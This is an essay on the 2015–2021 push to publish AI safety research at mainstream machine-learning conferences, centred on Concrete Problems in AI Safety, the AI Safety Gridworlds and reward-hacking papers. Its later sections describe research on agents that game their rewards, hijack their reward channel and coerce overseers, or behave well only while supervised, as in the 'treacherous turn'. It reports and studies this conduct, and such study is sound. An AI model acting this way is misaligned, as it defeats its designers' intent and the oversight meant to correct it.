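# The Case for Publishing AI Safety Research in Mainstream Machine Learning Venues to Gain Credibility

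## What the argument claimed and why it arose

Catastrophic risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence, by accident or misuse, causes harm on a global scale, up to human extinction. Between about 2015 and 2020, many people who worried about this risk argued that research on preventing it should appear as ordinary machine learning papers, at the same conferences as the rest of the field's work. They thought a good paper might make AI systems safer. They also expected the papers to make the worry respectable, and respectability to bring researchers, money and the trust of policymakers. This second argument depends on several causal steps, each of which could fail.

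### How machine learning papers earn standing

Reputations in machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds systems that learn from data, rest on conference papers rather than on journal articles, as they do in most sciences. The leading conferences are NeurIPS (NIPS until 2018), ICML and ICLR. Authors submit a finished paper, a few other researchers review it, the authors respond to the criticism, and senior researchers decide whether to accept it. In the mid-2010s the big conferences rejected roughly three in four submissions. Employers and hiring committees treat a list of accepted papers as a rough measure of ability, so a doctoral student choosing a topic has to consider whether reviewers will like it.

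The papers accepted through this process form the conference's main track. Conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single theme. Workshop organisers set a lower bar for acceptance and often let authors submit the same work to a main track later. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) co-sponsored a workshop at NIPS in 2016. According to CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, it had 29 papers, and the purpose of such workshops is to "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue".

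Authors can also bypass reviewers by posting a preprint, a public copy of the paper, usually on the arXiv repository. Most machine learning researchers read preprints, so a paper can reach the whole field without a conference. Main-track acceptance adds the endorsement of competitors who could have rejected the paper, and a slot at a well-attended meeting. Viktoriya Krakovna is a founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. In *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015), she reported that NIPS accepted only 400 papers that year, while almost 4,000 people attended, nearly double the previous year's number. She concluded that most of them were there to learn and socialise.

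### Two reasons to value the same paper

A safety paper could serve two purposes: making AI systems safer through its result (the direct rationale), and making concern about catastrophic risk respectable by appearing in a mainstream venue (the credibility rationale). People often held both rationales.

One example is Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley published at NIPS in 2016. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from what they do. In the older version, a machine watches a person who acts as though nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this into a game in which a human and a robot receive the same score, but only the human knows the rule that produces it. They proved that the human can do better by acting less efficiently to teach the robot than by simply performing the task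 as well as possible, because a robot that understands the goal scores more for both of them later.

Someone who fears that a powerful system will pursue a badly specified goal can value the paper directly, as the start of a design in which the machine stays uncertain about the goal and keeps learning it from people. The same person can also be pleased that NIPS reviewers accepted a paper on the problem, written in their own vocabulary of games and rewards. These reasons are independent, because the paper would still have been accepted if its method proved useless for advanced systems, and its theorem would still be true if it had appeared only on a blog. In a report for the Future of Life Institute on the conference, Krakovna listed the paper among those relevant to long-term safety and also wrote that she was happy to see so much safety content there.

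### What researchers thought of the worry, 2014 to 2016

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that machines much more capable than people could escape human control, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking took up the theme in public. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates AI safety's entry into mainstream attention to 2014 and 2015. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and OpenAI was founded. Little of the early attention came from people who built AI systems. Their field had been through "AI winters", periods when grand promises failed and funding dried up, and many researchers had learned to distrust large claims about thinking machines, whether hopeful or fearful.

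Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known dismissal in a February 2015 interview, which Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reproduces. His comparison was overpopulation on Mars. In hundreds of years Mars might be overpopulated and its people might be dying of pollution, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng added that nobody had even landed on the planet yet.

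People quoted Ng's line as ridicule, and it would not have encouraged a student to make a career of the subject. His actual claim was milder. He allowed that some AI might turn dangerous in hundreds or thousands of years, but objected that this was too far away to know how to work on. A well-posed technical problem would partly answer that objection, whatever venue it appeared in.

Ng's later remarks fit the milder reading. Krakovna reported that at a NIPS symposium in December 2015, Ng repeated the overpopulation comparison, this time about Alpha Centauri, but also said that someone should do long-term safety research, even if Ng did not. Ng now argued that even the best forecasters cannot see five years ahead. Murray Shanahan, one of the organisers, pointed out that if everything beyond five years is uncertain, human-level AI in twenty years cannot be ruled out. *The Google of China Says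 Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported in March 2016 that Ng did not object to other people forming committees on the matter, but said "I don't want to be on it".

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was also at the symposium and thought AI safety was both overblown and underemphasised. This was because, in his view, the media made the danger look imminent, while research problems such as making a system interruptible and keeping its goals stable got too little thought and money. NIPS hosted this discussion with Ng, Legg and Facebook's Yann LeCun on the programme, which is evidence against the idea that the subject was unmentionable.

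The word "fringe" comes from a slightly later dispute. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* quotes a 2018 *New York Times* account of a meeting at which Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued against the writer Sam Harris. Etzioni objected partly that the people worrying about superintelligence were philosophers, social scientists and writers, not researchers working on AI. Among AI scientists, he said, the concern was "very much a fringe argument".

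Safety in a narrower sense was not disreputable. In *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, an attendee reported that speakers at the 2016 event discussed automated vehicles, health care and proper hazard analysis. People there generally believed that long-term questions, such as whether humans could keep control of AI systems, were not a serious issue. So the disrepute, where it existed, applied to worries about catastrophe. This gave safety papers an opening, but a researcher could welcome them without taking catastrophic risk any more seriously.

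In August 2015, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) published an overview titled *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It noted that highly credentialed machine learning researchers had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter. Open Philanthropy's staff could not tell how many of them meant to support research on losing control of advanced systems, which was one of many topics in a document linked from the letter. The staff also found that very little of the existing work came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning.

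### Earlier versions of the argument

The idea of winning respect through peer review is older than the interest in machine learning conferences. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser wrote *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped to found in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its first ten years, the institute had published nothing in established peer-reviewed journals. Muehlhauser thought that journal papers would make it look more credible to donors and its views "less cult-like", and would help some really smart people to make progress on the problem. He reasoned that busy academics would not risk their time on something that had never passed review.

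Yudkowsky replied sourly in the comments that after publishing in a journal "so that academics would be allowed to talk about it without losing face", one would have to write a second essay to explain the ideas to anybody who wanted to know them. He was complaining about academic prose, but he conceded that publication gives people social permission to discuss something.

Muehlhauser soon posted the opposing case too, in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He argued that journal articles take time, money and expertise, and that editors dislike novelty. Articles on websites seemed to have drawn more attention and done more good, and it was easier to influence academics who were already established. One commenter replied that readers who know a topic can judge a paper directly, but readers from neighbouring areas cannot, so they use peer review as a cue to how much weight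 the paper deserves.

By October 2013 the argument had moved towards machine learning. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, by then MIRI's executive director, spent a day with three critics of its strategy: Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, and two Stanford researchers, Jacob Steinhardt in computer science and Dario Amodei in biophysics. In MIRI's edited transcript, Karnofsky said MIRI could do a lot of good "by raising the profile of this issue in the right academic community", meaning Steinhardt's colleagues in AI more than the mathematicians it had been courting. Yudkowsky's evidence against academics was that they said foolish things about the problem. Karnofsky replied that this happens wherever no field exists yet, and that people get much smarter about a subject once it has "gained a little bit of cred".

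Yudkowsky was not persuaded, partly because the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, had tried to engage academics and, in his view, failed. MIRI (2014) later published a summary of the disagreements, which all five participants had approved. It lists Karnofsky and Amodei as thinking it is relatively easy to rally people behind safety issues, and Yudkowsky as thinking it is hard.

Three months later, in a conversation with Muehlhauser whose notes MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt suggested that the institute's trouble with other researchers might come more from "cultural distance and communication distance" than from the difficulty of its ideas. To motivate AI safety, Steinhardt would leave superintelligence aside and start with badly engineered systems, since society relies more and more on autonomous software and somebody has to work out how to avoid unacceptable errors.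 Muehlhauser had once drafted a similar piece titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs", and remarked that some people were not excited about the framing.

### Karnofsky's post of May 2016

In a May 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky returned to these questions as a funder and announced that potential risks from advanced AI would be a major priority for the year. Karnofsky argued that there was at least a 10 per cent chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, arriving within twenty years, and that little work was being done on the dangers.

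Karnofsky wanted leading machine learning researchers to play leading roles in thinking about the risks. According to the post, their fields "culturally and institutionally" gave them little incentive to engage. The organisations already working on the problem had few ties to mainstream research. Karnofsky did see some signs of change. Private labs had expressed informal interest, and many strong academics had applied for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants.

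The post also describes two ways a well-meaning funder could do damage. First, publicity about the risks could lead to exaggerated media stories and then premature regulation, and researchers who opposed regulation might become hostile to the whole discussion. Second, a funder who promoted a research topic before the field's leading figures had given their "input and buy-in" could cause people to take all risk-focused work less seriously. The second warning matters a good deal for the credibility rationale, because if good papers can raise the standing of safety research, a funder who pays for papers that experts find silly can lower it.

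To learn what researchers thought, Open Philanthropy's staff approached people they had no strong relationship with, and made a particular effort to find sceptics. They requested 35 conversations and held 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs and the rest with students and junior researchers. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the people they talked to had not spent much time on the question but, where they had opinions, seemed generally supportive of Open Philanthropy's views and goals, though Karnofsky did not claim that they agreed with everything. A couple were highly sceptical, and a few high-profile researchers the staff suspected were strong sceptics declined to talk. Karnofsky came away slightly more positive about the plan.

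Even if the ten people who did not talk were all strong sceptics, they and the couple of strong sceptics among the 25 who did would make up only about a third of the 35. But the sample was small and chosen by hand, and researchers have reasons to be agreeable to a foundation that is about to hand out grants. The conversations were also confidential, whereas stigma, the damage to a researcher's reputation or career from being seen to take catastrophic risk seriously, affects what people say in front of colleagues. Private sympathy is compatible with considerable stigma, since each person may keep quiet in the belief that the others would sneer. It is equally compatible with no stigma among people who had simply never had a reason to think about the matter, and the finding that most had not spent much time on it is some evidence for this second explanation.

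### The argument in six premises

Nobody in these years seems to have written the whole argument out. Put together from its parts, it needs six premises.

1. Capable researchers stay away from catastrophic risk largely because the subject is disreputable.
2. Parts of the worry can be stated as technical problems that reviewers at mainstream venues accept.
3. Acceptance raises the standing of the worry itself, beyond that of the narrow result.
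4. That standing brings people, money and the attention of policymakers.
5. These arrive in time and go to relevant work.
6. The gain exceeds the cost in research time and in distorted choice of topic.

The argument depends on all of the first five premises. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold about a third of the time. The sixth premise concerns whether the resulting benefit justifies the resources spent on the papers. The direct rationale needs only an honest version of the second premise, because a useful result is useful even if it impresses nobody.

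The advocates were less united on the first premise than they appear. Karnofsky's 2016 complaint about incentives comes close to it, but a field can fail to reward a topic without despising it. In 2013 Karnofsky had instead said that academics lack "cause neutrality", the habit of choosing problems by their importance, and pick them somewhat at random. Ng thought there was nothing productive to do. Yudkowsky saw that almost nobody worked on the problem but declined to offer a theory of why. If Ng was right, researchers needed problems they could work on. If they lacked cause neutrality, they needed some other reason to care, such as money or curiosity. Making the topic respectable would address the cause only if researchers were avoiding it because it was disreputable.

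The second premise had the strongest support. Steinhardt acted on it by organising workshops. In the call for papers for a NIPS workshop that CSER co-sponsored, Steinhardt (2016, *CfP*) asked how to deploy autonomous systems safely "on a scale where human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible", and gave self-driving cars as an example. A reader could take that as a question about traffic or about losing control of AI. In June 2016, Olah introduced "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and others, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, writing that it was "essential to ground concerns in real machine learning research". Researchers disagreed about how much work this takes. Steinhardt and Amodei had told MIRI that a plain-English description would be enough, since academics know how to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve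 between half and four-fifths of a problem before anyone else would work on it.

Muehlhauser stated the third premise in 2011, writing about journals. He hoped that publication would make the institute's views look academically credible "in general". The commenter who described peer review as a cue for outsiders explained how publication could add credibility, but only for the paper that passed review. These writers gave hardly any argument that this credibility would carry over to a larger claim that no reviewer had assessed. Karnofsky's warning about research without buy-in assumes a similar link, but one through which such research lowers the larger claim's credibility.

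Muehlhauser also held the fourth premise with respect to donors and clever recruits, and Karnofsky held it in 2013 when predicting what "cred" would do. By 2016 Karnofsky also saw a way to attract researchers without relying on prestige. Work on technical problems could build a research community, which would be hard to do "in the absence of concrete technical challenges", and people who join because a problem is interesting do not need the subject to be prestigious first. Daniel Dewey's 2017 field-building plan, also for Open Philanthropy, shared the aim of enlarging the community. On policy, Open Philanthropy's staff thought regulation premature in their 2015 overview, and guessed that the perceived need for it would fall if computer scientists appeared to be paying more attention to the risks.

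Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about the timing in the fifth premise. Karnofsky told MIRI that the problem was too big for one team and had to become a field like string theory. Yudkowsky would have been keener on this if he could see how everyone could learn to build a safe AI without anyone having known how to build an unsafe one five years earlier. As for relevance, Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that a growing field could be valuable even if its early work was not, but he thought growth would go best if the people Open Philanthropy supported were doing "good and plausibly useful work".

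Hardly anyone argued for the sixth premise. Muehlhauser's second list from 2011 is an early case against it, and at the 2013 meeting Muehlhauser added that published work on safe AI might help somebody build unsafe AI, a drawback unrelated to time. Yudkowsky unintentionally gave a good example of a distorted choice of topic. MIRI was then promoting the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty from mathematical logic about how a system can trust a successor that reasons by the same rules. Yudkowsky told the others that it might never come up in a real AI, but that it was valuable because it was "crisp and mathy, and people can work on it".

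## Turning a worry about catastrophe into a publishable paper

A reviewer for NIPS or ICML has a few weeks to judge several papers, and looks for claims that can be checked. An experimental paper normally defines a problem, chooses a metric (a number that measures success), runs existing methods as baselines and reports how far a new method beats them. A theoretical paper can offer a theorem instead. Even then, reviewers often disagree. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS gave a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. A paper with an unfamiliar subject and no baseline gives a doubtful reviewer an easy reason to reject it.

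Bostrom's *Superintelligence* concerned systems that nobody knew how to build, so nobody could run one, measure how dangerous it was, or show that a remedy had made it safer. A reviewer who found the argument convincing would still have had no result to assess. This obstacle was separate from stigma and would have kept the argument out of conference proceedings even if researchers had liked it.

The field was already familiar with some of the underlying problems, though. Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, described watching four White House symposia on AI that year. Speakers kept insisting on discussing only short-term issues, but then described their own research in terms of control, transparency and bias, which also matter for advanced systems.

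### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Conn then handed over to two guests: Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and Amodei, who had recently moved from Google to OpenAI. Amodei told Baum about two largely separate bodies of writing. Machine learning researchers had published on particular ways systems fail, but in scattered papers, often tied to one application. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written about machines smarter than people. Amodei found their work thought-provoking, but for the time being he wanted to stick to the kinds of systems people were building. He saw a "middle space" for general lessons about how these systems go wrong.

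*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was an attempt to fill that gap. Its six authors came from Google Brain (Google's deep learning group), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper was about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design.

The word "accident" covers harm of any size. It applies to both a broken vase and the loss of control that Bostrom feared, so a researcher can work on preventing accidents without deciding whether the second could ever happen. It also places the fault with the designer, as engineers are used to doing, and doesn't assume that the machine has hostile intentions. It leaves out misuse, the other main source of catastrophic risk, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists separately as "abuse" among related topics.

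Amodei and colleagues openly set aside extreme scenarios such as superintelligent agents with the wrong objective. They wrote that public discussion had dwelt on these scenarios, but that accidents could be discussed productively without them and that invoking them can lead to speculation without precision. A year later Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that the idea was to consider "not how powerful the systems are but conceptually what can go wrong". The same fault could occur in a program playing a video game and in an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people in every area). In the same interview Amodei rejected MIRI's view that disaster was the likely outcome, but saw no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity. So at least one of the lead authors took the possibility of catastrophe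 seriously but chose to write about the problem without invoking it.

The paper sorts accidents by where the designer's plan goes wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. They may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough, which is the problem of oversight. Or the objective may be fine, but the system may do harm because it is still learning or meets conditions unlike those it learned in. The paper illustrates all five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot and proposes an experiment for each that a small group could run.

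| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | A first experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the faster way to clean | A simulated block-moving task with vases in new places each time and no instruction to avoid them |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess | A simulated world in which an agent can distort what it perceives |
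| Scalable oversight | Throw out somebody's phone because it cannot ask about every object | Simple control tasks in which the agent sees its reward in only 10 per cent of episodes |
| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet | A set of toy worlds with catastrophes that a careful learner could predict |
| Distributional shift | Apply habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | A speech recogniser that reports low confidence when noise or an accent defeats it |

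"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested remedies and explained their flaws. To prevent side effects, a designer might penalise the robot for any change to the room, but the robot would then try to stop everybody else from changing it. The designer might instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That fails if the robot is holding a heavy box, since suddenly doing nothing means dropping it. Another idea was to penalise influence, measured by empowerment, a quantity from information theory that captures how precisely an agent can control what happens next. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, because its owner can only press it or leave it alone. A doctoral student could write a paper about fixing any of these flaws.

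Google's announcement of the paper called for grounding concerns in real research. In it, Olah described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative", and the five problems as minor today but important for future systems. In the paper, Amodei and colleagues credited a "futurist community", including MIRI, with studying some of these problems more philosophically, and expected their own empirical approach to be "robustly useful" against many kinds of risk, both near and distant.

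If research on cleaning robots does not help with far more capable systems, somebody worried about catastrophe has little direct reason to do it, and only the credibility rationale is left. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that the problems would get worse as systems became more autonomous and acted in more complex surroundings. But it had no evidence yet that the solutions would keep working, and it called the risk of larger accidents "more difficult to gauge".

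Amodei and colleagues' paper, the most influential of the whole effort, seems never to have passed peer review. Google's own publication list gives it only as a preprint. Its standing must have come from elsewhere, and possible sources include the authors' employers and publicity. MIRI noted in a newsletter that Google, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy had presented the paper on their blogs, and that Bloomberg, *The Verge* and *MIT Technology Review* had covered it. In the Open Philanthropy post, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper highly but disclosed that four of its authors were friends and technical advisors of the organisation.

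Amodei and Olah later helped found the AI company Anthropic. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, one of them, apparently Olah, called the paper "almost a kind of political project". Many people did not take safety seriously then, so the aim was to collect problems that researchers would agree were reasonable, often ones already in the literature, and to recruit credible authors at several institutions. The speaker had talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing, but thought that the choice of problems had not held up well and that the paper had mattered more for building consensus.

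These are memories from years afterwards, and founders tend to think well of their own early work. But the remark about the problems is easier to believe because it is a concession. If the account is right, much of the persuading happened in conversations before the paper came out, and the names on the first page gave it the credibility that reviewers are supposed to provide under the credibility rationale. This is good evidence that a technical paper can make the subject more respectable, but poor evidence that it has to appear at NIPS to do so.

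### One fear, from argument to experiment

One fear that researchers turned into a publishable problem was that a machine might seize control of its own reward. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. The reward has to come from a physical device, such as a sensor or a set of transistors. A sufficiently capable agent might take over the device, set its reward to the maximum, and resist anybody who tried to take it back. Researchers call this wireheading. Amodei and colleagues thought it especially worrying when a person supplies the reward, because the agent would then have an incentive to "coerce or harm them".

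That sentence does appear in "Concrete Problems", as part of the last of six sources of a broader problem called reward hacking. In reward hacking, an agent finds a solution that satisfies the formal objective but defeats its purpose. The paper's other examples are much less alarming. A robot whose reward depends on how much bleach it uses might pour bleach down the drain. An advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still, whatever their merit. In one real experiment, an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from a nearby computer. Researchers who would never have discussed wireheading had seen bugs like these in their own work.

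Amodei and colleagues anticipated that a sceptical reviewer might dismiss a bad objective as the designer's mistake rather than a topic for research. They argued that the cases have general causes, such as an agent's limited view of the world, and that a method for dealing with a general cause would be a real contribution.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt, Krakovna, Legg and two others, then gave the problem a definition. It distinguishes the true reward from the reward that the agent observes. The agent's task is to do well by the true reward even though the observed one may be corrupt. Ordinary noise is easier to deal with because errors in both directions cancel out over many observations, whereas corruption can push the observed reward consistently the wrong way. The definition covers a software bug, a deceived supervisor, and an intelligent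 agent that hijacks the channel and awards itself the maximum. The paper cites Bostrom for the last case. This version of the worry passed peer review at IJCAI, a long-established conference on AI in general.

The toy environment came a few months later in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper that introduced a set of tiny worlds resembling board games, none larger than ten squares by ten. In one of them, based on a suggestion by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, the agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. At each step, every watered plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out. The agent's reward is the number of plants that look watered. One square holds a bucket, and when the agent stands there, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered to it, even as the plants dry out.

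The environment also has a second score, hidden from the agent, which counts the plants that really are watered. Leike and colleagues called this the performance function. They divided safety problems into two types by comparing the visible reward, *R*, with the hidden score, *R*\*. If the two are the same, the designer has asked for the right thing, and achieving it in awkward conditions is a robustness problem. If they differ, it is a specification problem. Robustness problems partly correct themselves, since an agent that copes better with surprises also earns more reward. An agent with a faulty reward function gains nothing by correcting it, so Leike and colleagues thought specification problems probably deserved priority.

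They then trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. They repeated the training 20 times from different random starts and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. In the tomato world, both algorithms learned to collect a high visible reward but did badly on the hidden score because they used the bucket. Leike and colleagues said this was to be expected because neither algorithm has a mechanism for avoiding it. The experiment was valuable mainly because it gave other researchers a problem, a metric and two baselines to beat. The team compared this with image collections such as ImageNet, which had sped up progress in computer vision.

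Leike and colleagues also discussed whether the test was fair. An agent has no obvious way to tell that the bucket is a cheat rather than, say, a sprinkler system that waters everything at once. Reinforcement learning researchers normally assume that the reward defines the task, and by that standard the agent under the bucket has succeeded. Leike and colleagues deliberately violated this assumption because they expected real designers to make such mistakes and wanted agents that follow the spirit of an instruction.

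The tomato world keeps the logical core of the original fear, which is that what the agent measures differs from what people want, so an agent that gets better at pursuing the measurement does worse at the job. It leaves out most of what made the fear frightening. The agent does not need to discover how its reward works or plan a takeover, because the designers put the bucket on the map and an agent moving at random will eventually step on it. Nobody tries to remove the bucket, so the agent has nobody to resist, and the only damage is that some tomatoes dry out. Somebody who doubts that a machine could ever outwit its operators can accept every measurement in the paper without changing their mind.

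Leike and colleagues wrote openly that they had chosen the problems with very powerful agents in mind. For another of their gridworlds, they cited Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so. In that world, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present and none otherwise, which they compared to diesel cars built to cheat on emissions tests. But they left out interpretability (working out what goes on inside a system) and scalable oversight because these were harder to express as gridworlds, not because they thought them unimportant.

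Later mathematical work recovered some of the generality. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, six years after "Concrete Problems". It calls a stand-in reward "unhackable" if changing behaviour to raise the expected stand-in reward can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that, if the agent may choose any behaviour, including randomised ones, this holds only when one of the two reward functions is constant, giving the same reward whatever the agent does. So any useful but imperfect stand-in can be hacked by some possible behaviour. The theorem does not show that a real agent would find that behaviour or that much harm would follow, but unlike the tomato results, it applies to systems of any capability.

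Researchers still use the gridworlds to test systems newer than the algorithms that first failed in them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports results for language model agents. In one world, the agent should reach a goal without pushing a box somewhere it can't be retrieved. The agents averaged 32.3 points on the visible reward and 22.8 on the hidden score. That 9.5-point gap is close to the maximum box penalty of 10, so they must have pushed the box into a corner nearly every time.

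### Workshops and the main track

The workshops show how broadly organisers had to describe the subject. Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell and three other academics ran the 2016 NIPS workshop on Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, which had 29 papers. CSER presented it as a workshop on AI safety that encouraged leading researchers to publish on the topic. The organisers' abstract for the event CSER sponsored is about reliability engineering. They wanted to know when a system that has worked well will continue to do so, and they named self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as applications. They did not mention catastrophe, and a participant could have attended without learning that a centre for the study of existential risk had helped fund the event.

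The title of the following year's NIPS workshop, *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, was closer to the original concern, since alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend. In 2019 the organisers of ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* workshop said they hoped to bring near-term and long-term researchers together. They invited work on safety problems in present systems and on those that more advanced systems might make worse. The programme covered specification, robustness and assurance (monitoring and controlling a system in use). Reward hacking appeared under specification, next to fairness in lending and hiring.

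Krakovna (2019) reports in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that about 100 people attended the workshop. Five of the 35 accepted papers dealt with long-term safety, and one of those proposed a private market in AI regulation. Fourteen were about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a system misclassify them. This reflected the submissions, since half of the near-term ones were on that topic. Researchers working on adversarial examples already had attacks, defences and scores to compare, but these examples are a robustness problem, a type that Leike and colleagues gave lower priority. The workshop's broad definition of safety attracted many people, but most of them would have done the same work anyway.

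According to the panellists, an agent that games its reward has in a sense found an adversarial example for the reward function, so progress on one problem could help with the other. They also warned that near-term and long-term problems may look alike without sharing solutions, which is the weak point in the "robustly useful" expectation of 2016.

Main-track acceptance was harder, and the papers that achieved it offered more than a toy-world demonstration. Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning included a theorem about teaching a robot. Amodei and colleagues cited the paper as one approach to side effects and to machines that prevent people from switching them off, but noted that practical systems of this kind were a long way off.

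*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which NIPS published in 2017, was much more practical. The OpenAI and DeepMind researchers who wrote it included Amodei, Leike, Legg and Paul Christiano, who had also worked on "Concrete Problems". In its method, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices, and the agent uses the predictions as its reward. The method could train agents to play Atari games and simulated robots to move about, with human feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions.

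This was recognisably the oversight problem from the year before, for which Amodei and colleagues had proposed giving an agent only occasional rewards, first in simple control tasks and then in Atari games. The paper also had everything reviewers usually ask for: tasks that other groups already used, a comparison with agents that received the real score, and a large saving in human effort. They could accept it simply as a better way to train agents. *Wired*'s article on the collaboration, which Wiblin recommended to listeners, instead emphasised the worry about catastrophe with the headline "Two Giants Of AI Team Up To Head Off The Robot Apocalypse".

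Of the early main-track papers, this one also best supports the direct rationale. Researchers later applied its method to language models, and one of Anthropic's founders recalled that this had been "the whole reason for scaling these models up". The method did not solve reward hacking. Leike and colleagues warned in 2017 that an agent could still game a learned reward that was slightly wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example, in which a similar method received 1,800 comparisons in a tomato world where only the first visit to a plant counts as watering it. In many of the comparisons, the better run spent more time on tomato squares, so the method learned to reward any step onto such a square, and the agent stayed on one plant indefinitely.

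### "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety"

Five years after "Concrete Problems", Steinhardt and John Schulman, who had both worked on it, joined Dan Hendrycks of Berkeley and Nicholas Carlini of Google in writing a new agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). It uses the same basic method, naming four areas, explaining why each matters, and listing research that people could begin within a few years. Robustness means withstanding rare events and attacks. Monitoring means detecting hazards, including hidden flaws such as one that makes a face-recognition system let in anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. Alignment means building systems that pursue human values that are hard to write down. External safety means using machine learning to counter dangers in how people handle these systems, such as cyberattacks. The paper also calls for many more benchmarks, as Leike and colleagues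 had.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" is more open about severe harms than "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Its definition of the field emphasizes "long-term and long-tail risks", and its introduction cites Chernobyl, the *Challenger* disaster and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. It uses the Boeing case to argue that competition pushes companies to cut corners and that regulators usually act only after a disaster, an argument "Concrete Problems" did not make. It also covers deliberate misuse, such as help with novel weapons, which "Concrete Problems" excluded by focusing on accidents. A NeurIPS workshop adopted the name "ML safety" in 2022.

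Hendrycks and colleagues wanted safety work to start early because designers begin by making most of the decisions that determine a system's safety, and because solutions need years of scrutiny. To illustrate the need for scrutiny, they cited a nineteenth-century proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map. The proof passed peer review and stood for years before anyone found the mistake.

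The new vocabulary left readers nearly as much room for interpretation as the old one had. "Long-tail" describes any rare event with large consequences, so a researcher could spend a career on long-tail events without forming an opinion about human extinction. The paper's first detailed example is a self-driving car that has to recognise a stop sign on somebody's shirt, or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down.

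## Whether a paper's credibility carries over to the catastrophic claim

Reviewers who accept a paper about recognising stop signs vouch only for its findings about stop signs. The credibility rationale also requires credibility to carry over from the accepted paper to the wider claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This could happen in three ways. Readers might meet the wider claim in the paper's introduction, infer that the paper's authors believe it, or come to it themselves by working on the narrow problem.

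### Introductions, authors and the work itself

A machine learning paper usually opens by explaining why its problem matters, so a safety paper could present the case for catastrophic risk to people who would never read Bostrom. If they found the experiments sound, they might consider that case more fairly. But writing a paper the field would accept often meant leaving the case out. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set superintelligence aside. The 2017 paper on corrupted rewards did cite Bostrom, but its reviewers could check only the definitions and results, so a reader who knows this has little reason to treat its acceptance as a judgment on his argument.

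In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain why the experiments give so little support to the introduction. They note that two papers could report similar experiments while only one presents the results as relevant to future systems. Presenting them that way requires the extra premise that lessons from present systems will hold for more capable ones, which is independent of what the experiments contribute. They argue that, in practice, the researchers who make this connection are those who already believe in it.

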